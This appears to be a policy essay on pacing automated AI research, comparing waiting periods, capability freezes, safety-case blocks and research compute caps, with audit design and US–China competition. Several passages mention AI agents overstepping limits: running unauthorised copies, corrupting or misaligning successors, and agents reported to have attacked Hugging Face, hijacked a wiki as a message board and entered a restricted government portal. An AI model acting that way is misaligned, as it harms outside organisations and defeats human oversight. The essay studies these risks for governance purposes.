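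The estimates may also explain why Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself. If its rivals did not wait, Anthropic would lose about two weeks of its lead by the time of full automation. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose about two months, and American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could therefore accept the longer wait much more easily as a law that binds everyone than as its own policy.

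### Freezes and safety assessments

A capability freeze bars companies from using models above a fixed level of ability for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) treats it as closely related to a waiting period. A six-month wait keeps researchers six months behind the newest models. Research also continues under a freeze, but the AI that helps with it stops improving, so the gap keeps growing.

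Members of the AI Futures Project favour stricter versions than Amodei's. In August, the group suggested that only models at least nine months old should do or assist AI research. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) lists several options for a temporary rule, including a six-month wait and a ban on using any model made after January 2026. By December, the newest model allowed under that ban would have been almost a year old.

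A cut-off date is easier to check than a level of ability, but it also excludes new models that are no more capable than the old ones but need less computing power to run. A limit on ability would allow these models, so companies could run more and more copies on the same chips, and research might keep speeding up even if no single model improved.

Another kind of block has no set length and keeps a new model out of use until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. The developer usually does this with a safety case, a written argument that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control, which outside assessors then examine. Amodei wants the government to have the power to impose this kind of block, as well as a waiting period. Ortutay quotes the proposal to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The government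 could stop a company from using these models internally as well as from releasing them.

| Rule | When a new model may join capabilities research | What officials have to judge | If nobody knows whether the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | After a set time | Whether the model is different enough to need a wait | It joins when the time is up |
| Capability freeze | Never, if it is above the fixed level | Whether it is above that level | It stays out if it is above the level |
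| Block until a safety assessment | When assessors accept the argument for its safety | Whether the argument is convincing | It stays out, provided that assessors resist pressure to approve it |

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block internal use of a model than move compute away from capabilities research. He mostly has in mind a system that uses risk assessments to determine when to block a model. elifland and romeo wrote their comparison partly in response.

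Internal use of new models is worth controlling. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst risks may arise there, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt its successor. A block that depends on an assessment also gives the company a reason to make its model safer, since that is the honest way to end the block sooner, whereas a fixed wait ends on the same day whatever the testers find.

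Westover doubts that assessors can do this job. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while the company and its investors pressed for approval. Westover expects the assessors to give way, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Regulators might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, which supports the point about loose judgement.

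Westover argues that even perfect assessments of a model's dangerous uses would not be enough, because a company might still discover methods that spies could steal and use without any safeguards. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. Rival companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and slowing down now would give them better evidence that a company is serious.

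Westover also worries that assessors might block models for too long, which could let an adversary get ahead. This is the opposite of the fear that they would approve everything, but either could happen if the standard is unclear. Companies might also avoid tests in which their models could misbehave, since a bad result could lead to a block.

The AI Futures Project objects to making the block depend on an assessment, but not to blocking internal use itself. elifland and romeo consider limits on research compute about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. Lifland also supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, despite the disputes this would cause, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

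A law could also combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum wait and letting assessors extend it if they found a serious problem. The company would then gain nothing by pressing for a verdict before the minimum wait ended, and a timid assessor could not let the company use the model any sooner. The minimum should be long enough for useful testing.

### Which version starts the clock

Developers save many versions of a frontier model, called checkpoints, during training, and they often keep improving the model after its release. A rule that imposes a waiting period has to specify which of these versions it applies to.

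A waiting period can fail if its clock starts too early or too late. If training takes 100 days and the developer registers an early checkpoint on day 10, a single 60-day clock for the whole model runs out on day 70, and the finished model needs no wait. If the clock starts only when training ends, researchers might use a nearly finished checkpoint in the meantime. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

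annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes giving each checkpoint its own clock. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, partly because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or a task lasts a long time.

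Training could continue during the waiting period. annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too, but that would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while training was paused, and might make a larger jump when it resumed.

If each version of a model has its own clock, a repaired model can be held back longer than the faulty one. Suppose testers find a fault on day 50 of a 60-day wait, and the developer fixes it by training the model a little more. Because the weights have changed, the clock restarts and the repaired model must wait until day 110, while the developer can use the faulty version from day 60. An auditor could avoid this by letting a repaired model keep its old clock if it was similar enough, but someone would have to define "similar enough". annawang's narrower emergency exception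 would let an auditor release one checkpoint early to deal with a particular incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision.

Developers might also avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least five points higher than the one before, and a developer improves its model by four points every month. After six months, the model has gained 24 points without a wait. annawang proposes comparing each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The second upgrade would then score eight points above that model, and the developer would have to stop using it for research. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Weak models would be exempt, so the rule wouldn't burden harmless projects.

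Even this comparison could miss improvements outside the weights. A company could get more research out of an approved model without changing its hash by giving it better tools, more time or more copies of itself to work with. The company might also be tempted to train an old model on a new one's answers. Under annawang's rule, staff could not use the new model for this during its waiting period, and the retrained old model would have a new hash and might need its own waiting period.

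### Using a new model during the wait

Anthropic's exception for safety and security work has a clear benefit. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's models found a large share of them. Withholding the best model from this work would leave known types of weakness open for longer, while attackers with strong models would not have to wait.

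But safety research can also improve capabilities. If a safety team used a new model to find a better training method, colleagues could build a more capable successor with that method without using the new model themselves. The proposal by annawang avoids much of this problem by allowing only safety testing during the wait, but it would also delay useful security work. A rule could instead allow safety projects and apply Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities research, which would prevent most such cases but exclude much safety research.

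Public release creates a larger loophole if the rule applies only to a company's own staff. Suppose two frontier developers release new models at the same time, and neither is allowed to use its own for 60 days. Each could buy access to the other's. If the models were equally good, the wait would slow neither company's research, and a developer that refused to buy from its rival would be at a disadvantage.

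One solution is what elifland and romeo call a uniform wait, which covers external as well as internal use. If that meant delaying release, the developer would lose two or three months of sales from each new model. A cheaper rule would let ordinary customers use the model immediately but forbid all frontier developers, including the one that made it, to use it for capabilities research. Sellers would then have to watch for research by rivals, who might buy access through a partner or describe their experiments as ordinary programming. Anthropic did not face this problem in late November because it had paused the general release of new frontier models anyway.

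Outsiders also need a way to check that a company is waiting. A hash identifies the weights the company registered, but it can't show whether someone is running a copy on other chips. Larsen and Dean would have companies record which model each internal job used and which research jobs it launched. An auditor could search those records for any use of a model before its waiting period ended. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a simple delay to internal use depends on such records, because a company could break almost any limit on research by using computers that nobody monitors.

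## Limiting the computing power spent on capabilities research

A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to capabilities research. Unlike a waiting period, it would let researchers use the newest model as soon as it was ready, but they would have fewer chips to run it and test its ideas. Larsen and Dean published a plan for such a cap in November 2026 through the AI Futures Project. The developer first reports how it used its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report, a step called verified compute disclosure. The developer then moves compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail.

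### From a log of every job to a limit

Under the plan, the developer logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the account responsible. For a research job, the developer also records the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For customers' work, the developer records which model answered, how much text the model handled and whether the developer will train on any of it.

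The links between jobs matter because agents start so many jobs. Suppose a researcher asks one agent to improve a training method, and the agent passes the task to ten others, which each launch 50 small runs. An auditor can use the links to trace all 500 runs to one request, when they would otherwise seem unrelated.

The company then labels each job as capabilities work or something else, using AI and human reviewers. The broad definition described earlier includes research agents, so a company can't escape the cap by replacing staff with AI.

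Next, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. Suppose it has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are four times as fast, and it uses 38 of the new ones for capabilities research. Research then uses 19% of the chips but 30% of the computing power. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because chips are broken, held in reserve or not yet switched on.

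Every two weeks or so, the company publishes a summary of the share of compute for each use, the conversion ratios, the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean would put the summary in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and move it as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them. But a chief executive who might be liable for a false figure has good reason to check it thoroughly before publishing.

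An outside auditor then verifies the summary. Larsen and Dean argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap that really restricted research would put companies under great pressure to cheat. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. No developer has yet worked under such a cap, so the 6% is an untested design target.

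The last step is the cap itself. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with two disclosures from an imaginary developer.

| Use of compute | Before the cap | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work later used in training | 2% | about 1% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

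Real developers may already use a larger share of their compute than this to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending.

### How much a cap would slow research

Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a fall from 64% to 19% would slow software progress to about 58% of its former rate ((19/64)^0.45), if research labour were unaffected.

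Research labour would fall too, though, because AI researchers run on the same chips. Suppose AI does three quarters of the research labour and the company cuts its agents in proportion to its research compute. Total labour would fall to about 47% of its old level, and software progress to about 38% of its old rate. If AI did all the work, progress would fall to about 30%. The company could avoid cutting its agents by running fewer experiments, but then more of their ideas would go untested.

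A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, considers a larger cut, covering compute for agents, experiments and final training runs. Takeoff here is the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people. The post's median estimate is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same curve, going from 64% to 19% would make takeoff about 2.6 times slower, or 0.38 times as fast, which is close to the figure above.

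Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Their colleague Lifland writes that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown.

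Because the cap is a percentage, the amount of research it allows grows with the company's total compute. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to Gan, who calls this a fast case. At that rate, a developer that cut capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute would be using as many chips for that research ten and a half months later as it did before the cut. Progress would still be slower than without a cap, because the developer would otherwise be using more than three times as many chips for the research by then. To hold research compute at the reduced level, a regulator would have to halve the percentage every six months.

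*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Capping capabilities research at a fixed percentage of compute doesn't change how fast compute grows, so by the same reasoning it would set progress back once and then let it continue at its old speed. However, the model excludes the possibility of rapid, self-reinforcing progress driven by software alone. If automated researchers were improving the software they ran on, starting with fewer of them would matter more.

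### Why developers might prefer a cap to a ban

A cap lets a developer keep selling its coding models, which the American ban, read broadly, would not. The developer can also earn money by using the chips that the cap frees from research to serve customers.

That assumes customers can use the chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's share-offering document, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. The document also warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit them. For example, a data centre built for very large training runs might serve customers less efficiently than one designed to serve them. A developer that could not sell its freed compute would eventually order fewer chips.

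The larger loss comes later, because next year's product depends on this year's research. At 0.58 of the old rate, a year of research would improve methods about as much as seven months did before, and at 0.38, less than five months did. A developer that adopted the cap alone would lose a three-month lead in about seven months at 0.58 of its rivals' pace, or in about five months at 0.38.

If AI makes each chip-hour of experiments more productive, a developer also gives up more when the cap makes it spend that chip-hour on serving customers instead. A company might readily accept a cap while demand for its current models exceeds supply, but object to it a year later when it has a large team of AI researchers and too few chips for them.

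### A fixed limit with a tax below it

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limiting the total compute that each company may use for research in a year, whatever its size. Companies below the limit would pay a tax that rose with their use, and it would start at a level of use high enough to exempt small firms. A separate limit would apply to the size of any single training run.

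Calero thinks a cap suits dangers that arrive suddenly, such as a model escaping control, because it limits the quantity that matters, the computing power spent on the research. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as society failing to keep up. It lets companies continue the research they value most and raises money that governments can spend on preparing. But the research that companies will pay most for may also be the most dangerous. Automated AI research could easily be an example, because its rewards increase as the feedback gets stronger. Companies will pay more as those rewards rise, so a fixed tax will slow them less and less.

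The limit on single training runs is a secondary safeguard. Calero cites an estimate, based on one company in one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so a limit on those runs alone would not cover most of the work that produces better methods. It would still stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. A very large run is also harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

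Calero would raise the cap for companies that show, in an approved safety case, that they could manage faster progress. The proposal would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research, but it depends on assessors who can judge safety cases, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this yet.

Calero also wants the limits to last long enough. Chips and methods keep improving during a six-month pause on large training runs, and companies can use this backlog of improvements, which Calero calls an overhang, to make up much of the lost time afterwards. A pause that ended before AI became dangerous could leave society with no more time at the dangerous stage than it would have had without the pause, or slightly less. Lifland makes a similar argument for slowing research as well as training runs. A limit on research compute slows the search for new methods, so fewer unused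 methods build up, though chips would still improve.

A fixed limit helps smaller companies catch up more than a percentage cap does. Suppose a leading company has a million chips, a follower has 250,000, and each uses 64% for research. Under a 19% cap they keep 190,000 and 47,500 research chips, so the leader still has four times as many. Under a fixed limit of 150,000, both keep 150,000, so the follower can catch up. Calero acknowledges that this would make some risks worse, since more companies would have the most powerful models. It would also make it harder for one company to pull far ahead.

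Calero is not sure that slowing AI is or will be a good idea, and presents the scheme as preparation in case it becomes necessary.

### A limit that waits for evidence

The Institute for Progress takes a similar approach. It would reward companies for moving chips and staff to other work once they crossed the thresholds it wants set for risky automated research, but it would not reduce research compute now. The other work could include serving customers, safety research and protecting society against what new models can do. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

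IFP gives five criteria for the policies it wants soon. They should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, avoid disadvantaging careful companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. A 15% cap starting in January 2027 would meet the criterion on the spread of existing AI, because it leaves more compute for customers. It would probably fail the criterion of being worth having if the danger is small, because delaying better AI by a year would be a large loss if automated research proved harmless.

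Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are therefore preparations. For example, IFP recommends that Congress give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. The center would write guidelines for managing rapid improvement and help industry develop ways to check what chips are doing, including a data center that outsiders could fully verify. A government that later wanted a cap would need much of this.

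The weakness of IFP's approach is that someone has to notice when a company has crossed a threshold, and the evidence may come late or conflict, as the benchmarks did in the summer of 2026. Larsen and Dean would accept the drawbacks of slowing down before the evidence is clear, while IFP would accept the risk of waiting for it. The choice depends on how quickly a dangerous acceleration could happen. A government could watch the thresholds and respond if it took years, but if it took a few months, companies would need to have their logs and auditors ready beforehand, and perhaps a mild cap would need to be in force already.

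### Who should pay for safety research

All these plans would take compute mainly from capabilities research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether the compute for safety research should come from serving customers instead. In Gan's model, a single developer starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, it needs 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI on the way.

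The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan made up the starting shares. The model's results therefore follow from those judgements and can't confirm them. Gan also reports results for a risk of 25%.

The danger at any moment is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S).

State risk is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use. Step risk is the danger that comes with each gain in ability, and pace is the speed of those gains. S is the amount of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.7 halves the hazard. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the share of compute for safety research from 5% to 10% makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

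Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capabilities research delays each new level of ability, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to the models in between. Customers then wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for additional chips, because the developer needs those chips for capabilities research until it reaches the final level.

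The last of these costs determines the result of the comparison. The table shows how much each source reduces the total hazard per unit of service that customers lose.

| Share of compute that customers can use at the end | If customers give up compute | If capabilities research gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (none of the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

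If customers can use more than 63.5% of compute at the end, it is better to take compute only from them. Below that share, it is better to take some from capabilities research too.

Gan then limits the loss to customers to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. At a constant rate, this allows the developer to raise safety research from 5% to nearly 15% of compute. If the developer does more of the safety research early, when it protects against more of the danger to come, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Among the rules Gan tested, also allowing cuts to capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

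How far this weakens the case for a cap depends on the starting shares. A company that spends most of its compute on capabilities research loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. With 64% in capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example, the two sources are about equally good. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that capabilities research is the better source even if customers could use every freed chip. Capabilities research also becomes the better source if society is willing to give up more service for safety.

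The model also omits some possible benefits of a delay. Gan assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level, and leaves out treaties, new laws and the responses of rival companies. Larsen and Dean want a year's delay mainly so that governments can act. Someone who shares that aim would value a delay more than Gan's comparison suggests.

Gan's equations also allow a rough check of the AI Futures Project's estimate. If the developer in the 18-month takeoff spent 64% of its compute on capabilities research, capping that share at 15% would extend the takeoff to about 27 months. That nine-month delay is somewhat shorter than the year Larsen and Dean expect, and the check is not fully independent because the two estimates share several assumptions.

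### Caps and waiting periods compared

elifland and romeo lean slightly towards a cap, though they say they could easily change their minds. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period does more in the long run, which is why they would ideally use both. If one turned out to be much easier to pass into law, they would support that one.

If AI at full speed would spend 12 months on the early part of takeoff and 3 months on the later part, a cap that halves the pace adds 12 months to the early part but only 3 to the later part. The AI Futures Project regards this as a serious drawback, because the later months are more dangerous and much more useful. By then, AI can help with safety research and with running institutions. A waiting period, by contrast, has more effect as the loop speeds up. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage the research or align its successor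 with its own goals.

The estimated delay from a 15% cap is about a year, whereas Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates don't show that caps are the better kind of rule, because they refer to different milestones and the 15% cap is a much more drastic measure than the wait.

Small failures of enforcement matter less under a cap than under a waiting period. A company that hides a few chip-hours of research under a cap gains very little, but under a waiting period, a few chip-hours with a forbidden model might be enough to get one excellent idea.

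### Mislabelled work and hidden chips

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes limits on compute as easy to measure and agree on, but fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards that a company must meet before going further and with direct limits on the speed of progress.

The auditor has to establish that the chips it can see are doing what the company reported, and that there are no others. According to Lifland, a company that wanted to cheat might describe capabilities research as something else, or do it on compute outside the records.

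The 6% error matters more when the cap is stricter. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 19% might really be using 25%. By the formula, its software progress would be about 13% faster than the cap was meant to allow, but still only about two thirds of the old rate. With a cap of 5%, the same error would more than double the company's research compute and make its progress about 43% faster.

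In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed leaving only about 5% of compute for capabilities research. At least 70% would serve customers and 25% would go to safety research. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

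Publication could make the safety research less useful, because a company might keep its production code out of experiments that everyone could read. The group therefore suggests starting at 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising the share gradually. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy data that other companies had generated with AI. Otherwise, they could indirectly use part of the 70% for research.

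Westover and Sheffield want to exempt work that uses very little compute from the rules. This makes an audit practical, since nobody can argue about every small job. It also limits what a cap can do, because an experiment that uses little compute sometimes leads to a very good method.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Better methods could offset some of the cut in computing power. If researchers learn to test an idea with half the computing power, a company with half as much for research can run as many tests as before. A cap would push researchers to look for such savings.

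The evidence on how much compute new methods require is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing each took to develop and how powerful the hardware was. Among those that needed substantial resources, the requirements doubled every year. This suggests that compute increasingly limits research, but Barnett doubts that compute caps would achieve much on their own.

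Under Barnett's trend, a cap might also weaken with time. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, while the compute needed for a major improvement only doubles. A company held to a fixed percentage could then make twice as many of these improvements as a year earlier. Companies can also reduce the compute needed to serve finished models. Under the cap, this would free no compute for research, but it would let them satisfy customers with fewer new chips.

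A regulator could lower the percentage whenever models improved faster than planned. The AI Futures Project's August plan includes this, and would have the government measure capabilities itself rather than rely on companies' own tests.

### Companies that start from different shares

A 19% cap would affect companies very differently. According to the formula, if research labour stayed the same, a developer that cut the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% would keep 58% of its rate of software progress. One that started at 30% would keep 81%, and one that already used less than 19% would lose nothing. A company with many customers and little research therefore has a clear reason to support a cap.

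Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg drew attention to the idea by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. Leicht adds that cynics might reply that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Such a company could present a commercial choice as restraint and gain on rivals that had to cut much more research compute.

A percentage cap would hurt a new company with no customers most. Such a company might have only research to do, so a 19% cap would leave about four fifths of its chips idle unless it rented them out or used them for safety research. Larger companies would have an advantage, because the cap would let them do more research for every chip they add, including chips that mainly serve customers. An exemption for small developers would help newcomers, but a large company might then split its research among several small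 ones. Regulators would therefore have to count related companies together, as Calero points out about fixed limits.

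## What a state would lose by holding back

A US law can hold every American company to the same limit, but it can't bind a company in China. A government that restricts automated AI research therefore faces much the same problem as a developer that stops alone, except that it could lose military power as well as revenue.

### The rival-state argument

Some people oppose restrictions because they think the state with the best AI will be able to dictate terms to the others. They argue that China is close behind the United States and won't stop just because America does, so an American limit would give China the lead. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, traces this argument to a belief that the first country to build something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do) will win because it will use the advantage strategically.

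Anthropic gives a fuller version in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States protects its advantage in compute by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Democracies then set the rules for AI, and Anthropic thinks China would also be more likely to cooperate on safety. In the other, the United States does nothing and Chinese companies catch up. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

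Some people who accept the argument still support limits. Amodei, for example, uses it to reject a halt but wants a mandatory waiting period. Whether a particular limit would cause the United States to lose its lead depends on how large the lead is, how China keeps up, and how much the limit would slow American research.

### How far ahead the United States is

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. Amodei's figure is similar. The newsletter essay *America First* starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and discusses whether it could therefore slow down alone. The estimates and the claim are compatible, since a country that cannot build the best model today may still match it half a year later.

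The gap in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of total compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

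National chip totals may be the wrong comparison. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. When CSIS was writing, China already had access to enough for a training run on about 100,000 chips, the scale of the leading American runs. But if training runs continue to grow on trend, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to supply.

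Kaplan's figures suggest that training runs are not China's main difficulty for now. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take under two weeks to do 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Chinese companies probably have a greater shortage of compute for the many experiments that come before a training run and for serving customers afterwards.

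### How much China gains by copying

China's AI progress depends partly on American work. Chinese companies distil American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it is only four to eight months behind. This implies that without new American work to copy, China would progress at a third to two thirds of its present pace. Even that may overstate its unaided pace, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models during that year.

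This means a state would lose less by slowing down than it seems. The earlier formula for how long a lead lasts assumes that the leader's pace doesn't affect the rival's. If China slows down when the United States does, the United States could advance at two thirds of its present speed and probably keep its lead. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period to cause a two-month delay, which would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead if China didn't slow down, and less if it did.

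Theft could erase the American lead whether or not the United States slows down. American companies can't yet keep out a determined state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterward. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed research and hurried to improve security.

Supporters of the rival-state argument could reply that the United States should improve security without slowing anything, which is close to what Anthropic recommends in its first scenario. In practice, security work competes with development for time and staff, which is partly why Anthropic delayed its training run in November.

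### Parrack's case that the United States can afford it

Parrack assumes that pacing makes AI safer and asks how it would affect American national security. Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example under a compute cap, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack was unsure at first but concludes that the United States could probably do this without seriously harming its security, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research.

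Pacing might not slow research much to begin with, since rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents had taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But the evidence comes mostly from one company, and better containment might have prevented the same incidents without slowing research. Avoiding setbacks would also make up for only part of the year's delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a strict cap.

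Parrack's main argument is that research speed increasingly depends on compute. Extra chips used to allow only more experiments, but now they also run more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, an advantage of that size makes research about 1.8 times as fast if people do all the labour, 3.1 times if AI does three quarters of it, and 3.5 times if AI does all of it.

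Parrack's own estimate is more cautious, at about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models (roughly the square root of 3.5), because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The table applies the same square-root rule to caps of different strengths. It assumes that both companies would otherwise spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research, that only the American one accepts a cap, and that neither copies the other.

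| American share for capabilities research | American research compute, relative to the Chinese company's | American research speed, relative to the Chinese company's | A six-month American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | Grows quickly |
| 37% | 2 times | 1.4 times | Grows |
| 19% | About equal | About equal | Stays about the same |
| 15% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times | Lasts about five years |
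| 5% | 0.3 times | 0.5 times | Lasts about a year |
| None | None | None | Lasts six months |

On these assumptions, an American company could accept the 19% cap in Larsen and Dean's example and still keep up with its Chinese rival. Parrack suggests that the United States could match China's research speed, or extend its lead by using twice as much compute for research as China does, and in either case use the remaining compute for safety and security. But if AI did nearly all the research and speed rose in proportion to compute, an American company under a 5% cap would do research at less than a third of its rival's speed and lose its lead in about eight months.

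The slow growth of the American lead is a problem for Parrack's argument. A country that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival for a year would extend its lead by almost a year of the rival's progress, yet the American lead is still only months. The advantage may not have had time to show, since AI has only recently contributed much to research, but it's more likely that copying has cancelled much of it. In that case, American compute can protect the lead only if American companies stop their methods and models from leaking. Parrack agrees that security matters, calling the lead "functionally illusory" without it, and counts the time to improve security as one of pacing's benefits.

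More compute also lets a country run more AI once the AI is built. If American and Chinese models were about equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, with plenty left for other work. The ratio could be higher if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each used half a unit for research, China would have half a unit left and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each separately matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15.

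Having nine times as many workers would not make up for those workers being much worse. In Chan and colleagues' example, a developer three months ahead is 100 times as efficient as its rival when progress is ten times as fast as today. The advantage in deployment would therefore protect a state well if it fell slightly behind, but poorly if it fell months behind during an intelligence explosion.

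### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack raises three objections to the compute argument. China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

CSIS describes the danger that China could pool its compute in a single project, and American competition law makes it harder for American companies to respond by doing the same. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, an American company with a quarter of the American total would still have more than twice as much as all of China, and without a cap it could outpace a single Chinese project. Under a 19% cap, though, it would have only about 0.4 times as much compute for research as a Chinese project that used all of China's compute for research. By the square-root rule, it would lose a six-month lead in about a year and a half. A government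 considering a strict cap would need to watch for signs of pooling and be ready to loosen the cap.

Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, help keep the ratio high. If they failed and China's compute tripled, the American company in the table would have only about a third of its rival's research compute under a 19% cap. Pacing would therefore make export controls more important. It could also make them harder to keep in place, because chipmakers whose American customers ordered fewer chips would have more reason to seek permission to sell to China.

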